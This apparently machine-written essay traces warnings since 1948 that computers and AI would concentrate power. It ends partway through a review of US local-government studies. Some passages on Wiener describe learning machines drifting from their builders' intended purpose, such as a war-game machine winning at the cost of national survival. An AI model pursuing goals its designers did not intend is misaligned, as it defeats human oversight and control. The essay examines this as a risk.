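# Early warnings that AI would concentrate power in a technical elite, and how they compare with later concerns

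## What was feared, and how to judge a warning

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work that otherwise takes human judgement, such as sorting applications, recognising faces or writing text. Since 1948, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener became one of the first to raise the concern, scholars and officials have warned that computers could concentrate power, letting fewer people make decisions that bind many others, with fewer checks on them. In the simplest version of this fear, decisions once made by elected or accountable people pass to a system that only a few people can build, read or change.

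Something close to this happened in the Netherlands. In 2013 the Dutch tax authorities introduced a program that scored applications for childcare benefit by how likely they were to be wrong. It counted the lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) recounts that the authorities penalised families on a mere suspicion of fraud drawn from the program's indicators, and that the public learned of the program only in 2019. The authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud, mostly from low-income families. The scandal brought down the government in January 2021.

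The case only partly fits the fear. One mother whose story Politico told received her demand for repayment in 2012, a year before the program was introduced, so the harshness did not begin with the software. Programmers also did not end up running Dutch benefits policy. The tax authority kept the power it had before 2013, but parents now also faced a score produced by a method they did not know existed. The cabinet did fall, which suggests that ordinary accountability still worked, though eight years late.

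Part of the difficulty is how such systems are built. In an ordinary program, somebody wrote each rule and can point to it. In machine learning, the method behind most current AI, programmers supply examples and a procedure that adjusts the program until its output fits them. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the full report on the Dutch case, describes "self-learning" algorithms as ones that change how they work without a human explicitly programming the changes. Nobody may have written down the resulting rule. It may also rely on a proxy, a seemingly neutral fact such as a postcode that tends to correlate with ethnicity, so nationality may still affect the decision after it is removed from the form.

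Machine learning also needs compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Compute for the largest systems costs so much that skill alone is not enough to build one, which is one reason to distinguish the technical elite from people who only own the systems or give orders to those who build them. The technical elite is the small group whose power comes from being able to design, build or run computer systems. Many writers treat the two groups as one. The 2024 paper *Can transformative AI shape a new age for our civilization?*, for example, warns of power gathering with "those who design, control, and own these technologies". Grouping them together does no harm while they agree, but if they disagree, a reader can't tell from this phrase which of them is expected to prevail.

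Giving an AI system an official title does not settle who holds power either. In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system named Diella to the cabinet and promised public tenders "100% free of corruption", as AP News reported in *Albania's prime minister appoints an AI-generated 'minister' to tackle corruption* (2025). A government agency oversees the system, and an IT expert told DW that there was no public evidence that it had begun making decisions autonomously. Prosecutors have since accused senior officials at the agency of rigging tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation*. The accusation is unproven, but studying the agency would still reveal more about who holds power over Albanian tenders than studying Diella would.

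### Five questions for every warning

Warnings about computers and power differ so much that it helps to put the same questions to each.

1. Who gains power? The candidates are engineers, managers, owners, states and the machines themselves.
2. By what means? A group might gain because nobody else understands the system, because it owns the compute, because it can threaten to switch something off, or because it no longer needs other people's work.
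3. What do others lose? It could be income, a vote that counts, or the chance to contest a decision. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) points to a subtler loss: when a policy fails and nobody can tell whether a human or a machine made the final decision, voters do not know whom to hold responsible.
4. How soon? A danger due in five years and a danger due in a century call for different preparations, and only a dated warning can be late.
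5. What would prevent it? The answer often reveals more about the author's theory than the warning does. Someone who asks for public access to source code thinks that secrecy is the trouble. Someone who asks for a break-up of companies thinks that it is ownership.

### Rule by experts, before the computer

The idea behind these warnings, technocracy, is older than the computer. It means rule by experts who hold power because of their knowledge rather than through election, and some of its early theorists looked forward to it.

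In *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921), the American economist Thorstein Veblen made the case for putting engineers in charge of industry. He argued that industry had become so interlocked that the technicians who kept it going could halt it within a few weeks by stopping work together. They could use such a stoppage to abolish "absentee ownership", roughly the ownership of useful things by people who do not work with them. A small council of engineers, advised by economists, would then allocate materials, power and transport, and would bar anyone trained in business from a responsible post.

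Veblen opened the chapter that lays out this plan by saying that there need be "no fear, and no hope" of such an overturn, though readers have often taken the plan for a prophecy. Engineers were employees whom the owners could dismiss. They had never acted together, and the public thought them "a somewhat fantastic brotherhood of over-specialized cranks". Even a successful strike would cause only a spell of hardship unless the population consented and the trained workers in transport and heavy industry gave active support. Veblen thus distinguished the power to stop a system from the power to govern with it, which later writers on computer experts have not always done.

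James Burnham, in *The Managerial Revolution* (1941), thought Veblen had picked the wrong people. He considered engineers and scientists "merely highly skilled workers", no different in kind from a toolmaker. To show who matters instead, Burnham imagined a car company and divided the people around it by what they do. Managers organise the materials, machines and labour to produce cars. Executives try to make the company profitable. Financiers move money and control among many companies, including this one. Stockholders mostly wait for their dividends. He argued that production cannot go on for a day unless somebody does the managers' job, and that managers could take over any part of the executives' job that production needs.

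Burnham therefore predicted that control would pass to the managers as production grew more complicated and owners withdrew from running it. The managers would not need to own anything, because the state would own the major industries and they would control the state. He dated the start of the change to the First World War and expected it to take about fifty years, perhaps less. It could happen without anyone intending it, just as capitalism had replaced feudalism without capitalists meeting to plan it.

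An obvious objection to Burnham is that in Soviet Russia, his best example, the Communist Party chiefs held power and the factory managers obeyed them. George Orwell took up this objection in *Second Thoughts on James Burnham* (1946) and called the mistake secondary. He cared more about whether oligarchy or democracy would replace capitalism than about what the oligarchs were called. That is reasonable from the point of view of people at the bottom of society, but it is less help to anyone trying to prevent oligarchy, because the right safeguard depends on who holds power. A professional code for engineers would not restrain a party chief who can have the engineers shot, nor would a law on share ownership restrain an official who owns no shares.

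In *The Power Elite*, the sociologist C. Wright Mills (1956) described the top of American society as an uneasy coalition of corporate, military and political leaders who moved in and out of one another's posts, rather than a group of engineers or managers. He argued that a seemingly permanent military threat had joined the interests of generals to those of large corporations, and that the country had no independent civil service of any weight to stand between them. The military had gained most from this and professional politicians had lost most. Mills gave experts a modest place. He allowed that some people at the top owed their positions to "expert knowledge" and that advisers often do the higher thinking for those who decide, but he held that members of the power elite command bureaucracies rather than serve in them. Mills was describing the United States of the 1950s and made no dated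 predictions, so the book works better as a rival account of who holds power than as a forecast.

Five years later, a president used a phrase that sounds much closer to the modern worry. In a televised farewell on 17 January 1961, Dwight Eisenhower warned that public policy could "become the captive of a scientific-technological elite". The transcript, in the National Archives' *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address (1961)*, shows how little can be concluded from the phrase alone. The warning takes up half of one sentence. Eisenhower had just described the reverse danger, that federal money would dominate the country's scholars, and he called the two dangers "equal and opposite". He did not explain how scientists would capture policy or how anyone would know that they had. His remedy was for statesmen to keep the various forces in balance.

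### What counts as anticipating a later concern

Some arguments made since 2022 go far beyond anything in Veblen or Mills. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote in the *Journal of Democracy* that a few people in control of superhuman AI would hold unprecedented power. Similar sentences are easy to find in older writing, but they should count as anticipation only if the earlier author made a claim that could have proved false, explained how the predicted outcome would come about, and expected something that rival thinkers of the time did not.

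Burnham's warning has the merit that it could be proved wrong. He predicted that the state would own the major industries within about fifty years. Anyone could check this in the late 1960s, and in the United States it was plainly false. No event would refute Eisenhower's half-sentence, which makes it safer but much less informative.

The mechanism matters because a warning can predict the right outcome without helping anyone prevent it. Suppose a reader of Veblen had concluded that engineers might one day seize control by going on strike, and had tried to keep engineers contented. If a small group then took power by owning machines that made most workers unnecessary, including the engineers, the reader could truthfully say that Veblen's book had raised the prospect of rule by a few, but would still have taken the wrong precaution.

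Orwell pointed out that several writers before Burnham had foreseen a society neither capitalist nor socialist, among them Hilaire Belloc in 1911. Orwell wrote that the thought that industry ends in monopoly and monopoly in tyranny was "not a startling one". A writer deserves little credit for repeating it. Burnham deserves some credit for the part that others disputed, since Marxists expected the workers to take over industry and defenders of capitalism expected the owners to keep it. Veblen also deserves a little credit for predicting that no engineers' revolution was near, which people tend to forget. By Veblen's account, the guardians of the established order were visibly afraid of some kind of overturn at the time.

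A warning's accuracy is separate from its influence. Orwell wrote that Burnham's book made "a considerable stir" in Britain and the United States, but most of its predictions about the war were wrong. An accurate warning may also sit unread in a journal for forty years. Showing influence requires evidence that a later writer read the earlier one, such as Burnham naming Veblen in order to disagree with him. Two similar paragraphs written half a century apart don't establish this.

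Hindsight makes early warnings harder to judge. Eisenhower remarked that hundreds of electronic computers had replaced every old blackboard to illustrate how expensive research had become and how heavily universities had come to depend on government contracts. A reader today may take the remark as a prediction about AI. Vague wording also makes it easy to credit a warning with too much foresight. Veblen repeatedly wrote that absentee ownership was secure "just yet", a phrase that fits any later date, and "elite" can describe whichever group ends up with power.

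Announcements can mislead in much the same way. When Diella joined the Albanian cabinet, it was too early to say that the fear of government by machine had come true. An undated notice from the Albanian government's Media and Information Agency, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, gives autumn of the following year as the target for first bringing AI into public procurement. *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*, published by 24 Orë in November 2026, still reported that a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, would soon join Diella in a new procurement system.

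The last mistake to avoid is remembering only the warnings that came true. Orwell's essay on Burnham is still a good model for avoiding this. Orwell listed four of Burnham's predictions, all of which failed: Germany would win the war, Germany and Japan would survive as the cores of great powers, Germany would not attack the Soviet Union until Britain had fallen, and the Soviet Union would lose. Orwell then compared the date of each piece of writing with the news, and showed that each forecast extended whatever was happening that month. Burnham described Russia as breaking apart when German troops were in the suburbs of Moscow, and as overrunning Eurasia when Soviet armies were advancing through eastern Europe.

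But Orwell agreed with Burnham that the general drift of the previous fifty years had almost certainly been towards oligarchy. Burnham's more serious mistake was about pace. Orwell thought that people impressed by power expect change to be faster and more complete than it is, so they "miscalculate" the tempo even when they have the direction right. A fair judgment of any of these warnings should therefore consider at least two things separately, the direction of change and how long it took.

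## Governing machines and computer experts: warnings from 1948 to 1977

Veblen, Burnham and Mills disagreed about which people would rule. At the end of 1948 Dominique Dubarle, a French Dominican friar and theologian with a passion for logic, asked whether a machine might take over part of the work of governing. He had just read *Cybernetics*, in which Norbert Wiener proposed a new science of control and communication in animals and machines. The book had been on sale since 22 October, only in English. Dubarle's article about it appeared in *Le Monde* on 28 December. Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, counts the article among the first in the general press on the new calculating machines. Almost no true computers existed at the time, and France had none.

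### A state that plays better than everyone else

*Règne machinal* (2021), a pamphlet by the French activist group Pièces et main d'œuvre, contains Dubarle's full text. Dubarle started from machines that existed or seemed near. Predictors already aimed anti-aircraft guns. Engineers were studying devices to let blind people read print by ear and others to search whole libraries for references, and he thought a machine could run a postal bank or play decent chess. All these machines gather and process information to produce a result, and he saw that the result could be a decision as easily as a piece of knowledge. According to Triclot, Dubarle missed that a single general-purpose computer could do any of these jobs with a different program, an idea that mattered later. That may be why he pictured one vast state-owned apparatus and did not consider thousands of privately owned machines.

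His argument for a governing machine, or *machine à gouverner*, went roughly as follows.

1. Some collective behaviour, such as trade or changes of opinion, shows statistical regularities. A machine could collect figures on production and markets, allow for how people react on average and for the measures open to a government, and work out what will probably happen next.
2. Human affairs permit only probable forecasts, but that is no obstacle in principle. An anti-aircraft predictor already estimates where a pilot who knows he is under fire will most likely fly.
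3. A machine can choose as well as forecast, at least within limits. The possibility of a chess-playing machine is enough to establish this.
4. Governing resembles a game as the mathematician John von Neumann had analysed games, with each player choosing in the light of what the others may do. This game has many players and incomplete rules.
5. A state with such a machine would be the shrewdest player on every front and the only coordinator of everyone's partial decisions. It could leave any other player to choose between almost immediate ruin and cooperation with the plan.

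Dubarle stressed that the state would get its way by playing the game, without using violence from outside it. As a hypothetical example, a steelmaker might want to cut its output to raise prices. A state that can predict how customers, banks and rival mills will respond could arrange imports and credit beforehand so that the cut would ruin the firm, even though the firm would be legally free to make it.

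When Wiener later translated the passage, he called the state the "best-informed player", but Dubarle's word, *avisé*, is closer to "shrewd". The difference matters for prevention. Publishing the state's statistics would help the other players if the state won only because it had more information, but they could still lose with all the same figures if it was better at working out consequences.

Dubarle did not expect any of this soon. The volume of information to collect and process quickly was a serious problem, but he thought the instability of human behaviour was a worse one. The rules of human affairs change during the game, partly because people react to how it is going. He pointed to the Gallup poll, which had just forecast the wrong winner of the American presidential election. He thought such changes might make the mechanical manipulation of human situations completely fruitless.

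As far as he could judge, prediction would be stable under only two conditions. Either most people stay unaware enough for skilled players to exploit them, perhaps with a way of paralysing the public's awareness, or people willingly leave decisions, for the sake of stability, to one or a few leaders with arbitrary privileges.

Dubarle thought that a few people would need power over the rest, or the public's ignorance, before the machine could work at all, whereas in the usual account the machine gives them that power. A government that wanted better forecasts would therefore have a reason to keep its citizens ignorant or obedient, even if it had no wish to oppress them. He feared a world state in which a "statistical" happiness for the masses would require deliberate injustice.

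Dubarle's argument would be stronger if he had shown that his two conditions are the only ones. He called them a hard lesson of cold mathematics but offered no mathematics for them. A forecaster could also allow for people's reaction to the forecast, or make a new forecast every hour so that gradual changes do little harm. Habit alone may be enough to keep people predictable, since millions of them can know that a shop predicts their purchases and still buy the same bread.

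As a remedy, Dubarle suggested only that the teams creating cybernetics add some serious anthropologists and perhaps a philosopher. Less than two years later, he was also less alarmed. In the September 1950 issue of the magazine *Esprit*, he wrote that the means for scientific government had hardly begun to exist and that there was time to think about it. In the same issue, the magazine's editor, Albert Béguin, still warned of danger, but from people, a "race" of technocrats who recognised no law except measurable efficiency. Triclot adds that by the early 1960s Dubarle was taking part in a seminar on the mathematical study of political and strategic problems.

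Pièces et main d'œuvre treat the electronic passes that people scanned to enter public places in 2021 as the outcome of a development that Dubarle's 1948 article had outlined. The passes bear little resemblance to what the article described, because the state's advantage there came entirely from forecasting people's behaviour, and checking a pass requires no forecast.

### Wiener's two fears

Wiener had worried about power before he read Dubarle. In *Cybernetics* he saw only a very slight hope that a better understanding of people and society would outweigh what the new field was contributing to "the concentration of power". He returned to the subject for general readers in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (Wiener, 1950). The quotations here come from the revised edition of 1954, in which he reproduced a long passage from Dubarle's article and answered it. Steve Heims, who wrote the introduction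 to a 1989 reprint, found the first edition blunter and more political. Wiener had presented that edition as a protest against organisations in which all orders come from above and none go back up. By 1954 he had attended two large meetings with business managers and felt less pessimistic.

Wiener feared that "a human being or a block of human beings" might use governing machines to increase their control over everyone else. He did not expect the machines to rule by themselves, because he thought them far too crude to show a thousandth part of a human being's independent, purposeful behaviour. He also warned that political leaders could do without the machines if they governed by techniques as indifferent to human possibility as if someone had designed them for a mechanism.

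Wiener believed that something of the kind was already happening. Government agencies on both sides of the Cold War were applying von Neumann's theory of games to military and economic conflict. He described the result as a sort of governing machine, made up of a mechanical technique and a machine-like group of people who used it to form policy. At the end of the chapter he argued that bureaus, laboratories, armies and corporations are also machines when they use people as cogs, whatever their parts consist of. In his account, therefore, the people who direct such organisations gain power, and engineers as such hardly figure.

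He also doubted that the forecasts would work, because machines could not yet account for the enormous range of human behaviour and could dominate only a society in which individual differences had disappeared. That condition is close to Dubarle's requirement that the public be ignorant or obedient. Triclot's *Norbert Wiener's politics and the history of cybernetics* traces the doubt back to *Cybernetics*, where Wiener rejected mathematical treatments of politics because social statistics rarely cover a long enough period and an observer can never stand outside the society being observed. If he was right, Dubarle's fourth step is the weak one, because a state that treats politics as a solvable game will often get the game wrong.

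Wiener worried about owners of industry at least as much as he did about generals. He expected them to install automatic machines wherever these promised a quick profit and to let the public "pick up the pieces". He considered the automatic machine the economic equivalent of slave labour, so anyone competing with it would have to accept a slave's terms, and he predicted far worse unemployment than in the 1930s. Wiener acted on these fears. In January 1947 he published a letter refusing to share his work with an engineer at Boeing, which was involved in guided missile programmes. He later corresponded with Walter Reuther, leader of the car workers' union, about a permanent joint council of scientists and trade unionists on technological change, but the council was never formed. Triclot points out that if Wiener kept his ideas to himself, others would soon reach them, possibly with less concern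 for the consequences, so he came to think that publicity was safer.

In the chapter that answers Dubarle, Wiener also raised a different fear, that machines might make decisions nobody would want, whoever owned them. His example was a chess machine that could improve by searching its record of past games. Its builders would have to decide what this learning could alter. Wiener called tendencies that learning could change "preferences" and fixed ones "constraints". Unless the builders made the rules of chess constraints, the machine might turn without notice into one that did a totally different task. The example had practical importance because Claude Shannon, of Bell Telephone Laboratories, had suggested that chess machines might be a step towards machines that evaluate military situations and pick the best move.

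Wiener used two stories to describe machines that make decisions. A machine that cannot learn carries out a request to the letter, like the monkey's paw in W. W. Jacobs's tale, which grants a father's wish for a hundred pounds through compensation for his son's death at work. A machine that learns is like the genie that a fisherman releases from a bottle, because it "will in no way be obliged" to make the decisions we would have made, or ones we could accept.

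Wiener's two fears are compatible. A machine can make terrible decisions without wanting power or being able to seize it, if somebody leaves the decisions to it. But a precaution against one danger may do nothing about the other. Wiener urged people to examine how a machine works before letting it decide their conduct. That is good advice for dealing with the genie, but it doesn't help against a dictator, who becomes more dangerous by understanding the machine well.

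Wiener (1960) developed the fear about learning in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* on 6 May 1960. He disputed the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what people have put into it, citing a type of program that played checkers (draughts). Such a program rates each possible move by weighing factors such as the number and mobility of the pieces. From time to time it stops playing, looks for the weighting that best separates the games it won from those it lost, and then plays on with that weighting. After 10 to 20 hours of training, such programs could clearly outplay the person who had programmed them.

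Wiener concluded that these programming techniques removed from the minds of designers and operators "an effective understanding" of many of the steps by which a machine reached its results. Because machines work much faster than people, people might gain that understanding only after the damage was done. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner has a ruinous stock of unsellable bottles by the time he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine trained on war games might likewise win on points at the cost of national survival if the rules of the game did not match what the country really wanted. Wiener wrote that people had therefore better be sure that the purpose they put into such a machine is the one they really desire. Nick Bostrom and others took up this worry decades later.

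Wiener's paper fits awkwardly with the idea of a technical elite. The factory owner and the general both lose, and the programmers gain nothing because they no longer understand what they have built. Their power was supposed to come from their ability to design and run the machines, but the machines Wiener described would weaken that ability. *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes some passages as strikingly close to later discussions of risk from AI. Evidence that the paper had actual influence comes from an American report that quoted it at length less than two years after it appeared.

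### People in rapport with computers

Donald Michael, an American social scientist, wrote the report, *Cybernation* (1962), for the Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions in California. He coined the word "cybernation" to cover both automation and computers. Most of the report concerns work and leisure, which was the part readers noticed. A review in Dissent at the time, also titled *Cybernation*, praised the pamphlet highly and went straight to whether industrial workers would soon have any working hours at all. But Michael also explained, more carefully than anyone before him, how computers might put public decisions out of the public's reach.

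The US government already used 524 computers, and Michael thought it would have to use more, because its problems involved too much data for people to analyse in time. Only a government could afford surveys on the necessary scale, so most of the data would be its own, and much of it would be confidential. He overstated the case when he called privileged access to information, at the moment someone needs it, a sufficient condition for gaining and keeping power. A clerk in a secret archive has privileged access but very little power, and a president can ignore an analyst who has seen all the data.

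Michael then argued that even if the government released everything, and rival parties had the raw data, the programs and their own computers to run them on, most people would still be unable to judge one program against another or tell whether the resulting policy was sensible. He thought this was already true of military policy, which rested partly on computer-based games with built-in assumptions about weapons and how an enemy would behave. In his view, secrecy only kept citizens from seeing that they could not have followed the argument anyway. He added that some military officers did not understand the assumptions either.

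If Michael was right, open records would not be enough to keep government accountable. But he asked more of citizens than democracy usually does. Few voters could check an engineer's calculations for a bridge, and they manage by relying on rival experts, inspectors and newspapers, and on noticing when bridges fall down. The same approach suits most of what governments do, though it works less well for nuclear strategy, where waiting for a failure is too dangerous.

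Michael also noted that companies had begun to recruit their top managers from engineering and laboratory administration, and that scientific advisers in government found that others often confused their role with that of policymakers. He thought many systems analysts had little patience with the slow and emotional side of democratic politics, and he worried that the emphasis on logic might favour authoritarian personalities, but he offered no figures for this. He had a better example of how computers could distort judgement: planners for survival after a nuclear attack studied mainly what a computer could process and pushed psychological and social breakdown into the background. Experts could therefore mislead a government without wanting power.

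Michael thought Congress might also lose influence because computer models needed long periods to work out, while its members voted relatively short-term appropriations. If programmes began to run far beyond members' time in office, he expected some of their responsibility to pass to the organisations that drew up the plans, such as the research institute RAND, and to the machines there.

His closing chapter looks twenty years ahead. He foresaw "a small, almost separate, society of people in rapport with the advanced computers", who would probably have to develop their talent from childhood and train as intensively as ballet dancers. Most other people would work short hours at public tasks that the government kept free of machines to avoid unemployment. They would turn towards private recreation and care less about public affairs. To him, this indifference and centralised authority together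 seemed to imply a governing elite and a public that accepted it.

Michael never said that the computer specialists and the governing elite were the same people, though readers can easily assume so. The specialists owe their position to talent and training, while the elite owes its position to central authority and everyone else's lack of interest. Under his forecast, politicians could rule with the specialists working for them.

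Much of Michael's forecast for 1982 proved wrong. Most Americans still worked a five-day week, and small computers were appearing on ordinary desks. Early in the report, Michael himself had noted that people with a few hours' training could already operate the smaller computers by plugging in ready-made instruction tapes. He might have answered that operating a machine is much easier than judging the assumptions in its program, which is still true.

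He was gloomy about prevention. He rejected a moratorium, since it would stop most other science and technology too. Companies that agreed among themselves to hold back would break antitrust law, and he doubted that Congress would create a strong enough agency in time to avert a crisis. Automation was weakening the large unions, which might have resisted it.

### Designers, and programs that nobody understands

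Michael's experts influence policy by advising policymakers, but the sociologist Robert Boguslaw thought that experts could influence it without persuading anybody. *The New Utopians* (Boguslaw, 1965) compares designers of large computer systems with writers of classical utopias, since both draw up a complete order for other people to live in. A designer decides which facts a system will distinguish, and everyone who uses the system must act within those distinctions. This gives the designer a great deal of power, even without formal authority and even if the designer sees the choice as purely technical.

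If a benefits office's program has a code for "refused work" but none for "refused work because a child was ill", every clerk will treat the two cases alike, even though no minister decided that they should and no parliament voted on it. This is policymaking that a voter would have trouble discovering. But a sceptic would ask whether the head of the office had told the designer to do it this way, or could have the program changed within a week. A designer has power over policy only to the extent that managers don't notice such choices, don't care about them or cannot afford to reverse them.

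Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave a reason why reversing them might become impossible. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions, and he was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he wrote that many programmers add to a large program over the years, patching the work of people who have since left, until nobody can state the rules it follows. Institutions come to depend on such programs, and no one dares to make a large change for fear that the whole system will stop working. Weizenbaum cited Wiener's 1960 warning and wrote that what Wiener had thought possible had long since become real. But Wiener's concern was that machines would become hard to understand by learning, whereas the programs Weizenbaum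 described became so through staff turnover and haste.

Since nobody understands the machine, knowledge of it can't be the source of anyone's power. The people affected by a decision lose the chance to contest it, and no one else clearly gains that chance. Weizenbaum's chief concern was responsibility. When officials say that the computer requires something, and programmers say that they only maintained their own part, everyone has an excuse. He rejected these excuses, arguing that there are always people who act and that belief in technological inevitability soothes the conscience.

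One of his examples shows such people at work during the secret US bombing of Cambodia. The Pentagon arranged for its computers to turn true reports of the strikes into false ones, and officials with access to the secret records believed what they read. In this case the people who ordered the falsification did gain power, and the officials' trust in the computer helped them.

Weizenbaum concluded that people should not give computers certain tasks even if computers could do them, including tasks that require respect, understanding and love between people. He called some proposed applications obscene. John McCarthy, who had named artificial intelligence and led a laboratory for it at Stanford University, replied the same year in a review titled "An Unreasonable Book". McCarthy found the book moralistic and incoherent. He was most alarmed by the suggestion that certain research should not take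 place because it rested on, or might lead to, an obscene picture of humanity. He thought this idea was so vague that activist bureaucrats could interpret it as they liked. He warned that moralising that is both vehement and vague invites authoritarian abuse, whether by an existing authority or by a new political movement.

McCarthy also worried about concentrated power, in this case the power of whoever decided which research was decent. This is a fair objection to Weizenbaum's remedy, because someone has to enforce a ban, and "obscene" is very little guidance. The objection is weaker against Weizenbaum's diagnosis. If a benefits program's own staff cannot explain it, giving researchers more freedom will not change that. A narrow rule, such as a duty to state the grounds for each decision, would not require anyone to judge what is obscene.

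### The case for managers

Another of Weizenbaum's arguments concerned large institutions rather than computer experts. He thought that computers had arrived just in time to save these institutions from their own growing workload, and had therefore protected them from pressure to reform. *Computers and the Mechanization of Judgment* (Mowshowitz, 1977) based a theory of who gains from computers on this kind of protection. Abbe Mowshowitz, who taught computer science at the University of British Columbia, delivered the text as a public lecture in New York State in March 1977, and the university issued it as a technical report the following month.

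Mowshowitz called it wishful thinking to suppose that computers could bring about real power-sharing as easily as they were consolidating power "in the hands of elite managers". Organisations could in principle use computers for either purpose, but he denied that the computer was a neutral tool, because the organisations that buy computers are hierarchies and they buy what helps a hierarchy.

Mowshowitz based his argument on the history of the factory, where owners had divided a craftsman's work into simple steps that machines or unskilled workers could perform. Computers now allowed top managers to split complicated decisions into routine parts in the same way, assign the parts to a combination of staff and machines, and eventually leave some of them entirely to a program. He expected middle managers to be displaced as craftsmen had been, and the gap between the top and the bottom to widen.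 A few managers would rise at the expense of the rest, whereas Burnham had expected managers to rise together as a class.

Mowshowitz divided the management hierarchy into those who set goals and broad strategy, and "specialized technocrats", including computer specialists, who had very limited authority over policy. The specialists found it hard even to connect their work with its effects on society. Power was therefore concentrated at the top while technical duties were spread among people below, and responsibility was, in his phrase, "everywhere and nowhere". This resembles Weizenbaum's complaint, except that Mowshowitz thought he knew who benefited.

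Yet Mowshowitz agreed with Boguslaw that technique shapes policy. His main example was welfare. Computers are good at tracking transactions, so attempts to use them in welfare reform tended to focus on fraud and standard reports, whatever the original aim. He expected the caseworker to become "a data gathering policeman". The Dutch childcare benefit scandal fits that prediction well. Mowshowitz also cited Ida Hoos's study of a 1960s attempt to apply systems analysis to welfare in California. He argued that the methods constrained the analysts' model, which led to arbitrary decisions about assumptions, data and objectives. He blamed this partly on the analysts' ignorance of welfare and partly on the drive to rationalise, which turns policy issues into technical problems.

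The two views differ mainly on that last point. Boguslaw's designers affect what happens to people, but if they do so by accident, without knowing which outcomes their choices favor, it is odd to say that they rule. The inventor of a paper form doesn't rule the people who fill it in. But an accidental influence can become deliberate once the designers notice it. Whether they ruled would then depend on whether their superiors also noticed and could replace them.

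The lecture gives better evidence for the losers in Mowshowitz's theory than for the winners. He reported studies showing that middle managers had lost autonomy and that some of their posts had disappeared. But he conceded that computers had had little visible effect on top managers, partly because management information systems had not lived up to their promise, and then suggested that investigators had been asking the wrong questions. Explaining away a missing effect in this way makes the theory hard to disprove. His example from the Vietnam War also poses a problem for the theory. To show how information becomes distorted in a hierarchy, he cited Pentagon reports that listed more destroyed bridges than the region could possibly have had. People who act on such figures do not have much control over events, even if they have a great deal of authority.

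Still, the rival predictions can be checked against what happens when a city government installs a computer. Either the people who run it begin to win arguments with mayors and department heads, or those who were already in charge win more often than before. By the time Mowshowitz spoke, researchers were studying which of these happened in American local governments.

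## Did computer experts gain power? Studies of American local government

American city governments were a good place to test the predictions of Michael, Boguslaw and Mowshowitz. Hundreds of cities bought computers at about the same time and used them for much the same work, but the cities differed in who was in charge.

The economist Anthony Downs laid the groundwork for these studies with a 1967 article in *Public Administration Review* on what cities got for the money they spent on computers. He observed that by then a major planning proposal needed a section on data processing to be respectable. But most detailed analyses of the benefits came from computer manufacturers, who emphasized how much better the information would be. Downs cared about "final payoffs", meaning improvements in what governments or private people actually did. A city that learns the age of every water main has better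 information, but the payoff comes only if it then replaces the right pipes.

Downs also asked how the new systems would affect the relative power of decision-makers. Kraemer and Dutton (1979), in *The Interests Served by Technological Reform*, adopted his definition of power shifts as "gains in one person's decision-making effectiveness made at the expense of another person's". By this definition, a mayor who makes better decisions with a computer's help gains power only if someone else's decisions become less effective as a result. Downs expected the gains to go to whoever controlled the computers. This gave the experts an obvious opportunity to gain power, since they might decide what the computers were used for if nobody else understood them.

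### What chief executives reported

For *Technology and Urban Management*, Dutton and Kraemer (1977) sent questionnaires in the spring of 1975 to all 403 American cities with at least 50,000 people and all 310 counties with at least 100,000. One questionnaire went to the chief executive and two to the manager of each data-processing installation. The response rate was about 80% in the cities and 70% in the counties.

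The researchers expected people who got more information to gain power, so they measured how far a government's computers served the person in charge, which they called management-oriented computing. Their index combined two questions to chief executives. The first asked how often departments sent them computer-generated reports, and the second asked how often their own staff used computer-generated information to prepare reports. The share answering "often" or "very often" was 43% for the first question and 56% for the second. Most of this information was simple. In a typical example from the researchers' field visits, a city noticed a problem of fairness in pay when a plain list of its employees in order of salary showed mostly police officers at the top.

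Executives who scored high on the index were more likely to say that computers had improved their decisions and had given superiors more control over subordinates. Enthusiasm for computers might have biased these answers, but the links remained, though somewhat weaker, when Dutton and Kraemer allowed for it. The amount of computing a government did was unrelated to the benefits its executives perceived. Heavy spending on advanced systems did not necessarily make a chief executive feel more in control, presumably because the systems served the departments that ran them.

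This is decent evidence that some executives felt more powerful, but weak evidence that anyone else had less power, because nobody asked the subordinates. The survey also put appointed city managers and elected mayors in the same category, so it could not show whether computers benefit professional managers in particular or just whoever is at the top. Dutton and Kraemer wrote only that their findings "indirectly supported" the idea of a power shift.

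### Five predictions and 42 cities

For the 1979 paper, Kraemer and Dutton separated the groups that the survey had lumped together. They drew five rival hypotheses from earlier writing.

| Hypothesis | Who should gain | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic | Top appointed managers | They control computing through central offices, and use it to watch subordinates and back up their own recommendations |
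| Technocratic | Planners skilled in statistics, modelling and simulation | Only experts understand what the systems can do |
| Old-style | Elected mayors and councils | Their formal authority lets them use computers to monitor officials or win votes |
| Pluralistic | Managers, planners and politicians together | All of them influence decisions about computing, and none controls it |
| Reinforcement | Whoever already runs the particular government | They adopt what strengthens their position and neglect the rest |

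Some scholars expected no shift at all, because officials can easily ignore a printout or interpret it to suit themselves.

The data came from 42 cities in 1976. All had more than 50,000 people and used computers, and Kraemer and Dutton chose them to vary in how advanced and how centralised their computing was. Six investigators, including Kraemer and Dutton, spent an average of three person-weeks on each city, interviewing officials and reading records. They then judged whether computing had raised, lowered or not changed the influence of each kind of official. Two investigators normally covered each city, and they went back to the case history if they disagreed.

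Officials used the computers much less than the talk of power had suggested. The most ambitious systems were data banks, which pooled facts about a city's people and economy. Each type of official made general use of them in only about 10% of the cities. In about half the cities, officials used them only in exceptional cases. Operational systems, which held the government's own records of spending, staff and workloads, mattered more. City managers made general use of these in about half the cities, for purposes such as monitoring departments and documenting policy positions.

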